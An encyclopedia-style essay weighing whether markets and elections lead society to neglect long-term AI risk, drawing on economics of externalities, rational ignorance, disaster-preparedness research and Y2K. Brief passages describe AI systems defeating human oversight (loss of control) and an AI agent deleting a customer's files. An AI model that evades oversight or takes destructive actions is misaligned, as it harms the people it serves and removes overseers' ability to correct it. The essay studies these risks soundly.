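# Whether economic incentives lead society to ignore long-term AI risks

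## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Whether economic incentives lead society to ignore long-term AI risks is an open question in AI governance. People who answer yes argue that markets and elections reward quick results, so companies, voters and governments neglect dangers that seem further off. Long-term AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. The risk is called "long-term" because its consequences would reach far into the future, though the harm itself could come soon.

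Some critics reply that societies usually act once they see a danger, and that predictions of neglect leave this out. Others think commercial interests increase attention to AI danger, because a company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful. The dispute draws on an older one about whether economic conditions decide which ideas people take seriously, as Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in the nineteenth century.

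The question reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic posted an accusation that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Later that month the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

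### The claim as a chain

VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a newspaper-style column for Axios, put the claim bluntly: the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies had let AI become powerful and "wildly lucrative" with "no serious effort to control it". A sentence like that packs several claims together. Taken apart, they form a chain of four steps:

1. Private incentives reward present gains.
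2. People and organisations therefore attend less to AI's long-term future.
3. Because few people attend to it, few people prepare for it.
4. Advanced AI then arrives before institutions are ready.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours covers most of these points in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. AI companies want to make money and feel pressure to develop the technology quickly, without fully accounting for the risks they impose on everyone else. Political leaders watch public opinion and the next election. The charity estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, while a single environmental organisation, Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. Even when institutions act, they act slowly. About fifty years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement.

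Any step in the argument can be false while the others are true. For example, incentives can reward present gains without making anyone inattentive to later risks. A company that expects lawsuits, or a ban after an accident, has a financial reason to think about disasters before they happen. It is unclear how strong that reason is in the case of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for the same system.

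People may also worry about AI without preparing for its risks, because they see nothing useful to do or expect somebody else to do it. Governments can also prepare without public attention, as they do for epidemics and wars that few voters think about in most years. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. The public can hardly have demanded the details of a programme it could not see, though the quality of the measures is open to doubt, since lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

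Finally, institutions can prepare in earnest and still be late, even if the people in them are attentive and unselfish. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

The slow response of institutions is therefore weak evidence for the claim about incentives. A scientific panel of the UN (2026) warned in July that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, but this doesn't show why they lag. The panel also found that AI was outrunning scientific understanding as well as government policy, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). Ignorance is a rival explanation to incentives, since nobody can prepare fully for something that nobody understands. To blame incentives,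 one has to show that people neglected the danger because they benefited from doing so. Useful evidence would be, for instance, that companies cut safety work when a competitor caught up with them, or that officials with long terms of office prepared more than those facing an election.

### Concern, salience and preparation

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "attention" for different things. One is concern, meaning what people say when asked whether a danger worries them. Pollsters measure it by recording how many respondents say yes. Saying yes requires no sacrifice, and the question itself makes respondents think of the danger.

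Salience is how high an issue ranks when people choose among everything that matters to them. It is usually measured with an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", with no list of answers. It can also be measured by asking people to rank issues or by looking at choices that involve trade-offs, such as votes and donations. Someone who lives near a geological fault may tell a pollster that earthquakes worry them a great deal, yet not mention them in reply to the open question. Polls on AI often find a similar gap between concern and salience.

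A measure of public concern about AI also has to distinguish between different worries. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, writes that people tend to treat job losses from AI and human extinction from AI as separate issues. She thinks this is a mistake, because in likely scenarios the two happen together. But a survey has to record respondents' own views, and Axios points out that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before talk of extinction reached them. A high rank for "AI" in a list of national problems may therefore be very weak evidence for the salience of long-term AI risk.

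Preparation means money, staff, legal powers and plans that exist before they are needed. One can measure it by reading budgets, counting qualified people, and checking whether an official could legally order a company to shut down a dangerous system at once and whether anyone has rehearsed a plan for what follows. Speeches and declarations do not count, nor does money that a legislature votes in response to a disaster. Voluntary agreements are harder to classify. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If so, the accord may contain plans, but it gives the government no power to enforce them.

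### Four terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. For example, a loud party on a weeknight keeps the neighbours awake, but the host may not take their lost sleep into account, even without disliking them. The research group AI Impacts applied this reasoning to AI in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of its examples, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The person believes that handing resources to such AI systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and is troubled by this. But one customer adds almost nothing to the problem, and hiring the AI lawyer would save the person $9,900, a large sum.

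AI Impacts gives another example, in which a developer must decide whether to release the largest AI model so far and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. Suppose the developer values humanity's future ten times as much as their own career. A 1 per cent chance of losing that future then matters as much to them as losing a tenth of their career (0.01 × 10 = 0.1). Calling off the project might mean losing most of their career, so they go ahead. If stopping meant losing the career entirely, they would have to value humanity's future a hundred times as much as their career before stopping made sense.

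The example depends on a condition that AI Impacts states: the danger must be uncertain or distant enough not to cancel the benefits of taking the risk. A developer who expects to die in the catastrophe within a few years would bear part of the harm, so the externality is smaller.

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each gains more by leaving it to others. In a shared student kitchen, everyone wants clean pans but would rather someone else scrubbed them. The AI version arises when a company thinks a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. If that is true, a company that holds back loses its lead and makes humanity almost no safer.

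Not everyone accepts that AI development has this structure. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, argued that racing a little faster gives a developer slightly more control over the future but slightly raises the chance that everybody dies, including the developer. With those payoffs, caution is the better choice for both the individual developer and the group, so their interests don't conflict. Shah added that he would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if a small lead could bring decisive power. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that talks with AI governance researchers had made him less optimistic about races. The payoffs matter more here than the developers' characters, and people who disagree about races often disagree about how much the winner would gain.

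Externalities and collective action problems can arise even when everyone involved has excellent foresight, as the party host and the students might. The other two terms concern time.

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a person or an economic model reduces the value of future benefits relative to present ones. Someone who would be equally happy with $100 today or $105 in a year has a discount rate of 5 per cent. In general, at a discount rate of r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today. At 5 per cent, $1,000 in thirty years is worth about $231 now, and $1,000 in a century less than $8. At 1 per cent the figures are about $742 and $370, so a modest difference in the rate can determine whether preventing a distant catastrophe seems worthwhile today.

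How much discounting can explain depends on when the harm would come. AI Impacts assumed in 2022 that in many scenarios decades would pass between the dangerous decision and its result. By September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent, as Axios reported. A yearly discount rate of 5 per cent reduces the value of something ten years away by only about 39 per cent, so ordinary discounting would not justify ignoring the risk for anyone who accepted Hubinger's figure. People may also care less about future strangers for reasons unrelated to a yearly discount rate. Even Shah conceded in the same discussion that, all else equal, a risk that affected only future people seemed more likely to him, because people would care less about it.

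Short-termism means giving near-term results more weight than one's own considered interests, or those of the people one serves, would justify. For example, a head teacher might put off mending a leaking roof so that this year's accounts look healthy, leaving the school with a far larger bill later. A high discount rate alone does not show short-termism, because it does not measure whether the weighting is justified. A very ill person who spends their savings discounts the future steeply but may be acting sensibly. To show that a government or company is short-termist, one must first say what its citizens or owners would want on reflection, which is seldom obvious.

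### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. A system must be able to defeat human oversight, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions, and anyone who thinks one of them very unlikely will also think loss of control very unlikely.

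Estimates of the risk vary widely. Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent probability to human extinction or a comparable disaster, according to 80,000 Hours. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups agreed that powerful AI was about 90 per cent likely by 2100. Their forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, and 80,000 Hours expects that both groups would give higher figures now.

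One can judge the claim about incentives without choosing among these estimates. If a company drops a safety test to beat a rival to market, the incentive has had its effect whether the true risk is 0.38 or 10 per cent.

The estimates depend partly on whether society ignores the risks, though. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considers risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks that political will and heavy investment could bring the risk from misaligned AI down to 7 per cent. Shah put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at around 90 per cent even without extra work by longtermists, people who give special weight to the far future. Much of his confidence came from expecting other AI researchers to heed warning signs and fix the problems, so his figure can't show that neglecting those problems would be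 harmless.

Ignoring a risk is a mistake only if the risk is real. A family on a hilltop, for example, makes no mistake by going without flood insurance. People can also take a danger seriously and still give it low priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should understand the existential threat but spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, because resources are limited. The economist Robin Hanson, in a conversation that Shah summarised before ChatGPT existed, wanted perhaps a hundred people to watch the problem while everyone else saved their effort until there were concrete designs to work on. Such designs now exist, so the advice is dated, but his reason for limiting effort at the time had nothing to do with profit or elections.

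## The case that private incentives lead people to neglect AI risk

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts page on the subject, thinks self-interest is not enough to stop people from building and buying advanced AI that could kill everyone, themselves included. She argues that people could know an AI system threatened humanity and still have private reasons to use it. Economists who study voting say that most people also have little reason to learn about such a danger, or to think about it honestly if they do.

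### How much a person would have to care

Grace's examples of the cheap AI lawyer and the developer with a possibly dangerous model rest on the same comparison. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that a person could remove by stopping. Let c be the cost of stopping, as a fraction of that person's career, and let V be how many times more they value humanity's survival than their career. Stopping is worthwhile for them only if

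p × V > c, which means V > c / p.

If stopping means losing the whole career, c equals 1 and V must exceed 1/p, which is 100 for the developer's 1 per cent risk. For one engineer among thousands, p might be about 0.001 per cent, which raises the threshold to 100,000. An engineer who could easily get a similar job elsewhere, and so would lose only a tenth of a career, needs to care only a tenth as much.

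For society, a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, since about 8 billion people are alive. Few people would think one engineer's career is worth that. AI Impacts concludes that, because of this externality, a person who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

The threshold rises further if the developer believes that somebody else would release the model anyway. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure of this. Stopping then removes only a tenth of the original 1 per cent risk, so V has to exceed 1,000 instead of 100. A developer who is certain of being replaced has no reason to stop, however much they care. If every developer reasons this way, together they can cause a disaster that each would have prevented if the decision had been theirs alone.

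Elon Musk reasoned this way in June 2025 when, after years of warning about AI, he said that it was happening with or without him, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, quote the remark in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They accept that incentives are part of the story but doubt that they are the largest part. Inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. He suffered the worst of the harm himself, so overconfidence can explain his error but an externality can't. Overconfidence may also explain some of the behaviour of AI developers.

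### Why it can pay to stay ignorant

The people in Grace's examples know about the danger. Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), gave a reason why many voters would never learn about such a danger. Learning about politics takes time, and a voter gains from it only if their vote changes the result. Bryan Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, gives the example of a voter who identifies a better candidate after an hour of study. That candidate's policies would be worth $100 to the voter, but if the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 10 million, the hour of study is worth a thousandth of a cent. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't learn something because the expected benefit of knowing it is negligible.

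Someone who buys shoes without trying them on gets sore feet, so most people learn enough to buy shoes that fit. They learn much less about politics. In the 1990s, according to figures Caplan reports, 46 per cent of American adults could name their member of Congress, and 30 per cent knew that House members serve two-year terms.

Even when their lives are at stake, people have little private incentive to become informed voters, because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election. Suppose the right election result would remove a 10 per cent chance that a voter dies in an AI catastrophe, and the voter values their own life at $10 million. The right result is then worth $1 million to them, but an informed vote is worth only ten cents if it has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.

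Mancur Olson extended this reasoning from voting to organising. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest, which is known as a collective action problem, while small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily. For example, a subsidy may cost the average voter a few cents and bring its recipients millions, so the recipients hire lobbyists while most voters never hear of it.

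AI companies and their investors resemble the recipients of the subsidy, and the general public resembles the voters. The comparison is imperfect, since extinction would harm each member of the public far more than losing a few cents would. Even so, each person would do best by letting others give up their weekends to campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that protests against superintelligence can draw only so many people while their demands are hedged, such as asking chief executives to promise a pause if every other company pauses too. That demand is itself meant to solve a collective action problem, because no company would have to stop alone. But Transformer attributes the small turnout to the movement's narrow appeal, so the turnout is weak evidence of free-riding.

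Ignorance alone doesn't lead to neglect, however. Suppose 90 per cent of voters know nothing and choose by tossing a coin, while 10 per cent are well informed. In a two-party race the coin-tossers split evenly, so the candidate who wins over most of the informed voters wins the election. Economists who defend democracy call this the miracle of aggregation, and it could apply to AI. If as many ignorant voters overrate the danger as underrate it, politicians still have to satisfy the people who understand it. To explain neglect, one needs a reason for voters to underrate the danger more often than they overrate it.

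### Why false beliefs can be cheap

Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, offers a possible explanation for why people who know little about politics are often very sure of their opinions, and why many of them make the same mistakes. He treats irrationality as a good that people consume more of when it harms them less. In what he calls rational irrationality, people hold pleasant false beliefs because being wrong does them almost no harm.

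A surgeon might like to believe that he operates just as well when drunk, but he gives up that belief because acting on it would bring lawsuits and drive patients away. When he votes, though, he can hold whatever false beliefs he likes about economics, since his vote will almost certainly not affect the result.

Caplan also gives a numerical example. Suppose that restrictions on foreign trade make every voter $1,000 worse off, but that each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing in them. If p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, a voter gains from the false belief as long as

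−$1,000 × p + $10 > 0,

that is, as long as p is below 1 per cent. In any large election it is far below that. Everyone therefore votes for the restrictions, and everyone ends up $990 worse off.

The theory also applies to AI, though more strongly to some people than to others. An ordinary voter faces almost no consequences for being wrong about AI risk. The voter can believe that clever people are handling the problem, that the warnings are science fiction, or whatever their friends believe, and it is even easier not to think about it at all.

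Shareholders have a little more incentive to believe that AI is safe. Someone with $20,000 in a fund of chip makers and AI companies will enjoy its growth more if they think the technology is safe. If they sold, they would give up the returns and make almost no difference to the companies. This incentive is weak, but it may be enough to sway their beliefs because they have so little effect on the risk.

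Employees of AI companies have much more to lose. Their pay, friendships and sense of doing worthwhile work make it pleasant to think the work is safe. An engineer who adds 0.001 per cent to the risk of extinction can easily treat that as zero. If 5,000 engineers each add that much and ignore it, together they have ignored a risk of about 5 per cent.

The theory fits the heads of companies and governments less well. Some of them could change the odds noticeably, so a comforting mistake might kill them. *Is Your Rationality on Standby?* quotes Caplan's view that people keep their rationality in reserve, "ready to emerge when error is dangerous". Leaders should therefore see the danger more clearly than voters do, and several do acknowledge it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder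 of Google DeepMind, once put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Denial is a poor explanation for people who say such things. Grace's argument fits them better, since someone can accept a high risk and still think a rival would take it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect many leaders don't feel the danger they describe. A person can repeat an alarming number because it sounds visionary, without picturing their own friends dead. If so, these leaders have kept their comfortable expectations, as Caplan's theory would allow, but it is hard to see how an outsider could check this.

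The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman complained in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that economists reduce human error to a choice by people who know they are wrong. He thought voters simply don't know better. Friedman and Stephen Bennett later argued that people can't judge whether information is worth having until they have it.

In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) answered that people make such judgements all the time, such as when they delete spam without reading it. He also denied that every error is either deliberate or a pure accident. A drunk driver doesn't choose to crash, but he chooses to drink and then to drive, and heavier punishments make such crashes rarer. Similarly, a person may not choose to be wrong about politics but may still refuse to listen to criticism because it upsets them.

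This disagreement affects whether explaining AI risk to people would change their minds. A clear explanation should help if people underrate the danger only because nobody has explained it to them. But if they underrate it because believing the danger is small is pleasant and does them no harm, they may forget the explanation or find a reason to dismiss it. Both accounts could fit the same person, since someone who has never heard the arguments is ignorant in Friedman's sense, and Caplan's theory matters only once they have heard them.

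### What politicians gain by preparing

Politicians who depend on such voters may have little to gain from preparing for a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this effect in American spending on floods, storms, earthquakes and fires. They collected data on voting, disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending included both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

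For each county, they compared total spending of both kinds over the three years before an election with the vote for the president's party. They controlled for permanent differences between counties, national swings in each election, disaster damage and the county's previous vote. The estimates therefore depend on whether a county's vote changed when spending there changed. Counties that already supported the president's party received more relief, which is one reason to control for earlier votes.

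Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Each additional vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness spending worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1 per cent, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage over the following election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. Their estimate rose to about $15 for each dollar when they included later years and allowed for interest and for wear on the levees and other works. An additional dollar would probably achieve less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Even so, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

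Healy and Malhotra do not attribute these voters' myopia to remembering only the last few months before an election, since relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over all three years. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The form of the spending mattered more than its timing, as relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals but not when it funded shared benefits such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the study could not test whether people would reward preparedness that they received personally.

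A disaster can make people care about preparation for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

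Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent preferred relief. The researchers also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

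Supporting a hypothetical governor has no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums since 1990 in which legislatures had asked voters to approve spending on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but voters who cared only about relief would probably not have approved so many.

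Both sets of results make sense if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. News programmes show helicopters rescuing people from roofs and rarely show a levee that held. Politicians may also misread their voters. Legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor. A legislator who believes that has little reason to publicise a new flood barrier, so voters hear even less about prevention they could reward. Rational ignorance explains this pattern better than any dislike of prevention.

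Evidence about floods applies only loosely to AI. Most voters know what a flood does, and a president who neglected the levees can still win votes with relief cheques, which would be impossible after human extinction. The comparison is closer for smaller AI disasters, where the study suggests that officials will get little credit for preparations that voters don't notice. Officials could get no credit for the White House's secret safety measures while they stayed secret, so those who work on them must have some other motive.

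### Whether cheap beliefs lead to neglect

A more serious problem with Caplan's theory as an explanation for neglect is that it predicts people will be careless about what they believe, but not whether they will worry too little or too much. If a false belief has no consequences for the person who holds it, alarm is as easy to indulge as denial. Some people enjoy feeling that they have seen through the official story, and predicting doom can be as satisfying as dismissing it.

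Caplan's own evidence suggests that the public tends to worry too much. He relies on a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans the same questions. The public was gloomier about the economy and more afraid that technology would destroy jobs, even when the questions concerned the next twenty years. In an essay published in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he says the public is also systematically wrong about toxicology and cancer. Research on those subjects has usually found that laypeople fear chemicals more than specialists do.

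People also seem more worried than excited about AI, by three to one in a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll reported in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed as a sceptic, doubts there is a meaningful chance of AI going terribly. Someone who shared both his doubts and his theory could regard the public's fear of AI as another mistaken belief that is pleasant or does its holder little harm.

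In the trade example, voters support a policy that costs them $1,000 each, because a single vote for it costs nobody anything. Frightened voters could support a ban on advanced AI in the same way, without thinking much about the medicines or cheap services they might lose. Caplan thinks that governments adopt bad policies mainly because voters want them. If he is right and the public is frightened of AI, one would expect governments to regulate it too heavily.

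Defenders of the incentive argument can reply that people who are alarmed about AI have to give something up to act on it. Going to meetings takes up evenings, and voting for a candidate because of AI may mean rejecting one with better housing policies. If few people make such sacrifices while companies keep attending the meetings, politicians can ignore the public's alarm and listen to the companies.

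This reply is plausible, but the argument now relies mostly on Downs and Olson. Voters neglect the issue because it isn't worth their time, and organised interests take advantage of that, so it hardly matters whether voters also enjoy a false sense of safety. The reply also makes the argument harder to refute. If both calm people and worried people who stay at home count as evidence for it, very little could count against it.

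A fairer test would examine how people's behavior changes when the costs change. Caplan gives an example of this kind of evidence when he notes that twentieth-century Americans learned to drive and forgot how to ride horses as the value of each skill changed. For AI, a law protecting whistleblowers from dismissal would lower c, the cost of acting, without changing the danger. If incentives had been keeping employees quiet, more of them should then speak up. If none did, the most likely explanation would be that they had seen nothing worth reporting or sincerely thought the work was safe.

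### People who act on principle

Some people do act when it isn't in their own interest. Millions vote in elections that none of them will decide, which is hard to explain with a theory that assumes a single vote is worthless. Others donate to causes that would be almost unaffected by the loss of their money. The researcher who publicly accused the leading laboratories in September 2026 had given up a job at Anthropic, one of the most successful companies in the field.

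Caplan thinks voters are unselfish and usually support whatever they believe is best for society, but that their beliefs are false. Yet unselfish voters have more reason than selfish ones to get their beliefs right. Suppose one candidate's policies would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, a total of $300 billion. A 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth $30,000 to society. A voter who cared about each stranger only a thousandth as much as about themselves would still value an informed vote at about $30, a decent return on an hour's reading.

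The same goes for Grace's threshold. Valuing humanity's survival at 100,000 careers is less fanatical than it sounds, because humanity has 8 billion members. An engineer reaches that figure by valuing each life at one eighty-thousandth of their own career. Anyone who adds up lives this way will resign over quite small risks if they think resigning would reduce them.

Grace would probably answer that few people add up lives in this way. As she points out, people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers, although the money would do the strangers more good. Someone may care a great deal about one drowning child without caring a thousand times as much about a thousand children. Voters may also get something for themselves, such as the feeling of having done their duty, and voting may take them only an hour. On this view, people would often act on principle when it takes little sacrifice,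 but rarely if they had to give up a career.

Principled people can also remove themselves from important decisions. If the most worried engineers refuse to work at AI companies, the companies hire people who worry less. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write that when OpenAI was founded in 2015, some people already thought making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching a rocket, and none of them were among the founders. The incentive argument can therefore hold even if a few people are conscientious, as long as others are ready to take their places.

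The argument is weaker when a resignation changes other people's minds. A company can replace an engineer's code within weeks but can't easily undo an accusation that has reached a mass audience. The 0.001 per cent in the earlier calculation covered only the engineer's technical work. An engineer who might persuade colleagues, journalists or a legislator has a larger p, so speaking out makes sense even if they care less about humanity. Few people who resign attract that much attention, and none can be sure of it beforehand.

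## The case that societies act once a danger is in view

Those who expect society to neglect long-term AI risks assume that most people will carry on as before while the danger grows. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters assume this too readily. He used the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a bloody revolution. Schubert thought many predicted disasters could have happened if nobody had worked hard to prevent them, but that people under pressure often do work hard.

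He said the bias arises because it is easier to extend a trend into the future than to work out who will try to stop it, and because people confuse warnings with predictions.

### Warnings and predictions

A warning describes what will happen unless people act, while a prediction describes what the forecaster expects after allowing for what people will probably do. A doctor who tells a heavy drinker that he will be dead in five years may be warning him, while privately expecting him to cut down.

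A simple formula connects the two. Let D be the disaster and A be serious action to prevent it. Then

P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | no A) × P(no A).

Suppose the chance of disaster is 40 per cent if nobody acts and 5 per cent if people do, and there is an 80 per cent chance that they will. The 40 per cent figure is a warning about what could happen if nobody acts, but the correct prediction, which accounts for the chance that people will act, is 12 per cent (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A forecaster with sleepwalk bias, who puts the chance of action at only 20 per cent, would predict 33 per cent.

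*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk may arise because forecasters assume different amounts of safety spending and regulation without saying so. The essay recommends conditional forecasts, which state the assumed response. Ryan Greenblatt's figure of 7 per cent for misaligned AI, for example, is conditional on political will and heavy investment.

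A forecast can also change what people do. Schubert suggested that people often predict disasters instead of warning about them in order to spur action. People expect somebody to act, so "disaster if nobody acts" alarms them less than "disaster is likely". Schubert calls a prediction self-defeating if it turns out to be wrong because it prompted enough work to prevent the disaster.

Accurate forecasts are still possible. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent if experts announce no risk, and falls by 0.4 percentage points for every point of risk they announce. A forecast of 50 per cent would be too high, because the true chance would fall to 30 per cent, and a forecast of 10 per cent would be too low, because the true chance would be 46 per cent. A forecast of about 36 per cent would be right, because 50 − 0.4 × 36 is also about 36.

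However, an exaggerated forecast can prevent more harm than an accurate one. In this example, if experts announced a 100 per cent chance, the true chance would fall to 10 per cent. Environmentalists have felt forced to exaggerate risks for similar reasons, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Muddling Through*. But it is hard to exaggerate repeatedly. In the conversation that Rohin Shah summarised, Robin Hanson complained that AI safety had thousands of "fans" who confidently predicted doom. He thought that when doom failed to arrive, people would learn to disbelieve any argument about AI risk.

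Schubert thought that sleepwalk bias was a reason to worry somewhat less about human extinction, but that other reasons might outweigh it. People who study such risks may already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He added that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too, since people who expect a danger to go away may do less about it.

The cartoonist Scott Adams made a much bolder claim, that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. When a reader brought this up, Schubert said he was not claiming people never sleepwalk into disaster. Another reader had already mentioned the First World War, which began after a diplomatic crisis of more than a month.

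Schubert then listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast for anyone to react, or people may be unable to tell whether it will arrive. Voters may care more about immediate problems. Conflict or free-riding may stop those who want to act, and the problem may prove technically harder than it looked. All of these could be true of AI, and free-riding and voters' focus on immediate problems are central to the incentive argument. Schubert and the people who expect neglect therefore agree about the obstacles and disagree mainly about how often people overcome them.

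### Why developers might fix problems as they appear

Shah is confident that AI researchers would fix problems in time because of a commercial version of the same idea, that nobody wants to build an AI system that works against its owner. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is a defective product, and a company that keeps selling it will lose customers, so in such cases the profit motive favours safety.

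Shah's newsletter also covered a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who explained the lack of interest in AI risk at the time without mentioning incentives. He thought people didn't care much because the arguments for the risk were not yet very compelling, and that they would take it more seriously if the arguments improved. Someone who already finds the arguments compelling should be more pessimistic, because they believe people have ignored a good case.

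Shah thought he and more pessimistic researchers probably disagreed about whether developers would really solve the problems or only patch them. A company has a strong reason to remove faults that customers notice, but less reason to remove those that will matter only in more capable systems or that harm people who aren't its customers. Shah thought the biggest disagreement was about the pace of progress. He considered gradual progress, which would let faults appear in weak systems first, much more likely than a sudden jump. If AI did jump suddenly to a very high level, he put the chance of doom at 70 per cent, though he had little confidence in that number.

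Companies sometimes leave a serious fault unfixed even when it could harm them. In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach its Fukushima nuclear plant. The company had not raised the plant's defences when a wave of about that height struck in March 2011, and the state later had to take the company over.

### Four dangers that people saw coming

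The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, began with a short-term incentive. Computer memory cost about $1 per byte in the early 1960s, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Programmers saved money by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900.

Congress held its first hearing on the Y2K computer bug in April 1996, when estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs already ran as high as $600 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*. The United States eventually spent about $100 billion, and estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. When 2000 arrived, some credit card companies billed customers twice and some Medicare payments were late, but the Senate committee on the problem found no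 serious disruption. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), it judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) thinks that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had significant problems. A leading consultancy had expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin concluded that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

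In defense of the spending, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Senate committee added that latecomers had benefited from tools and experience that Americans had already paid for. Quiggin replied that Italy used computers widely, and that if relying on other countries' work was so effective, Australia should have done it too. This is a good objection to Australia's spending but a weaker one to America's, since some country had to develop the tools first.

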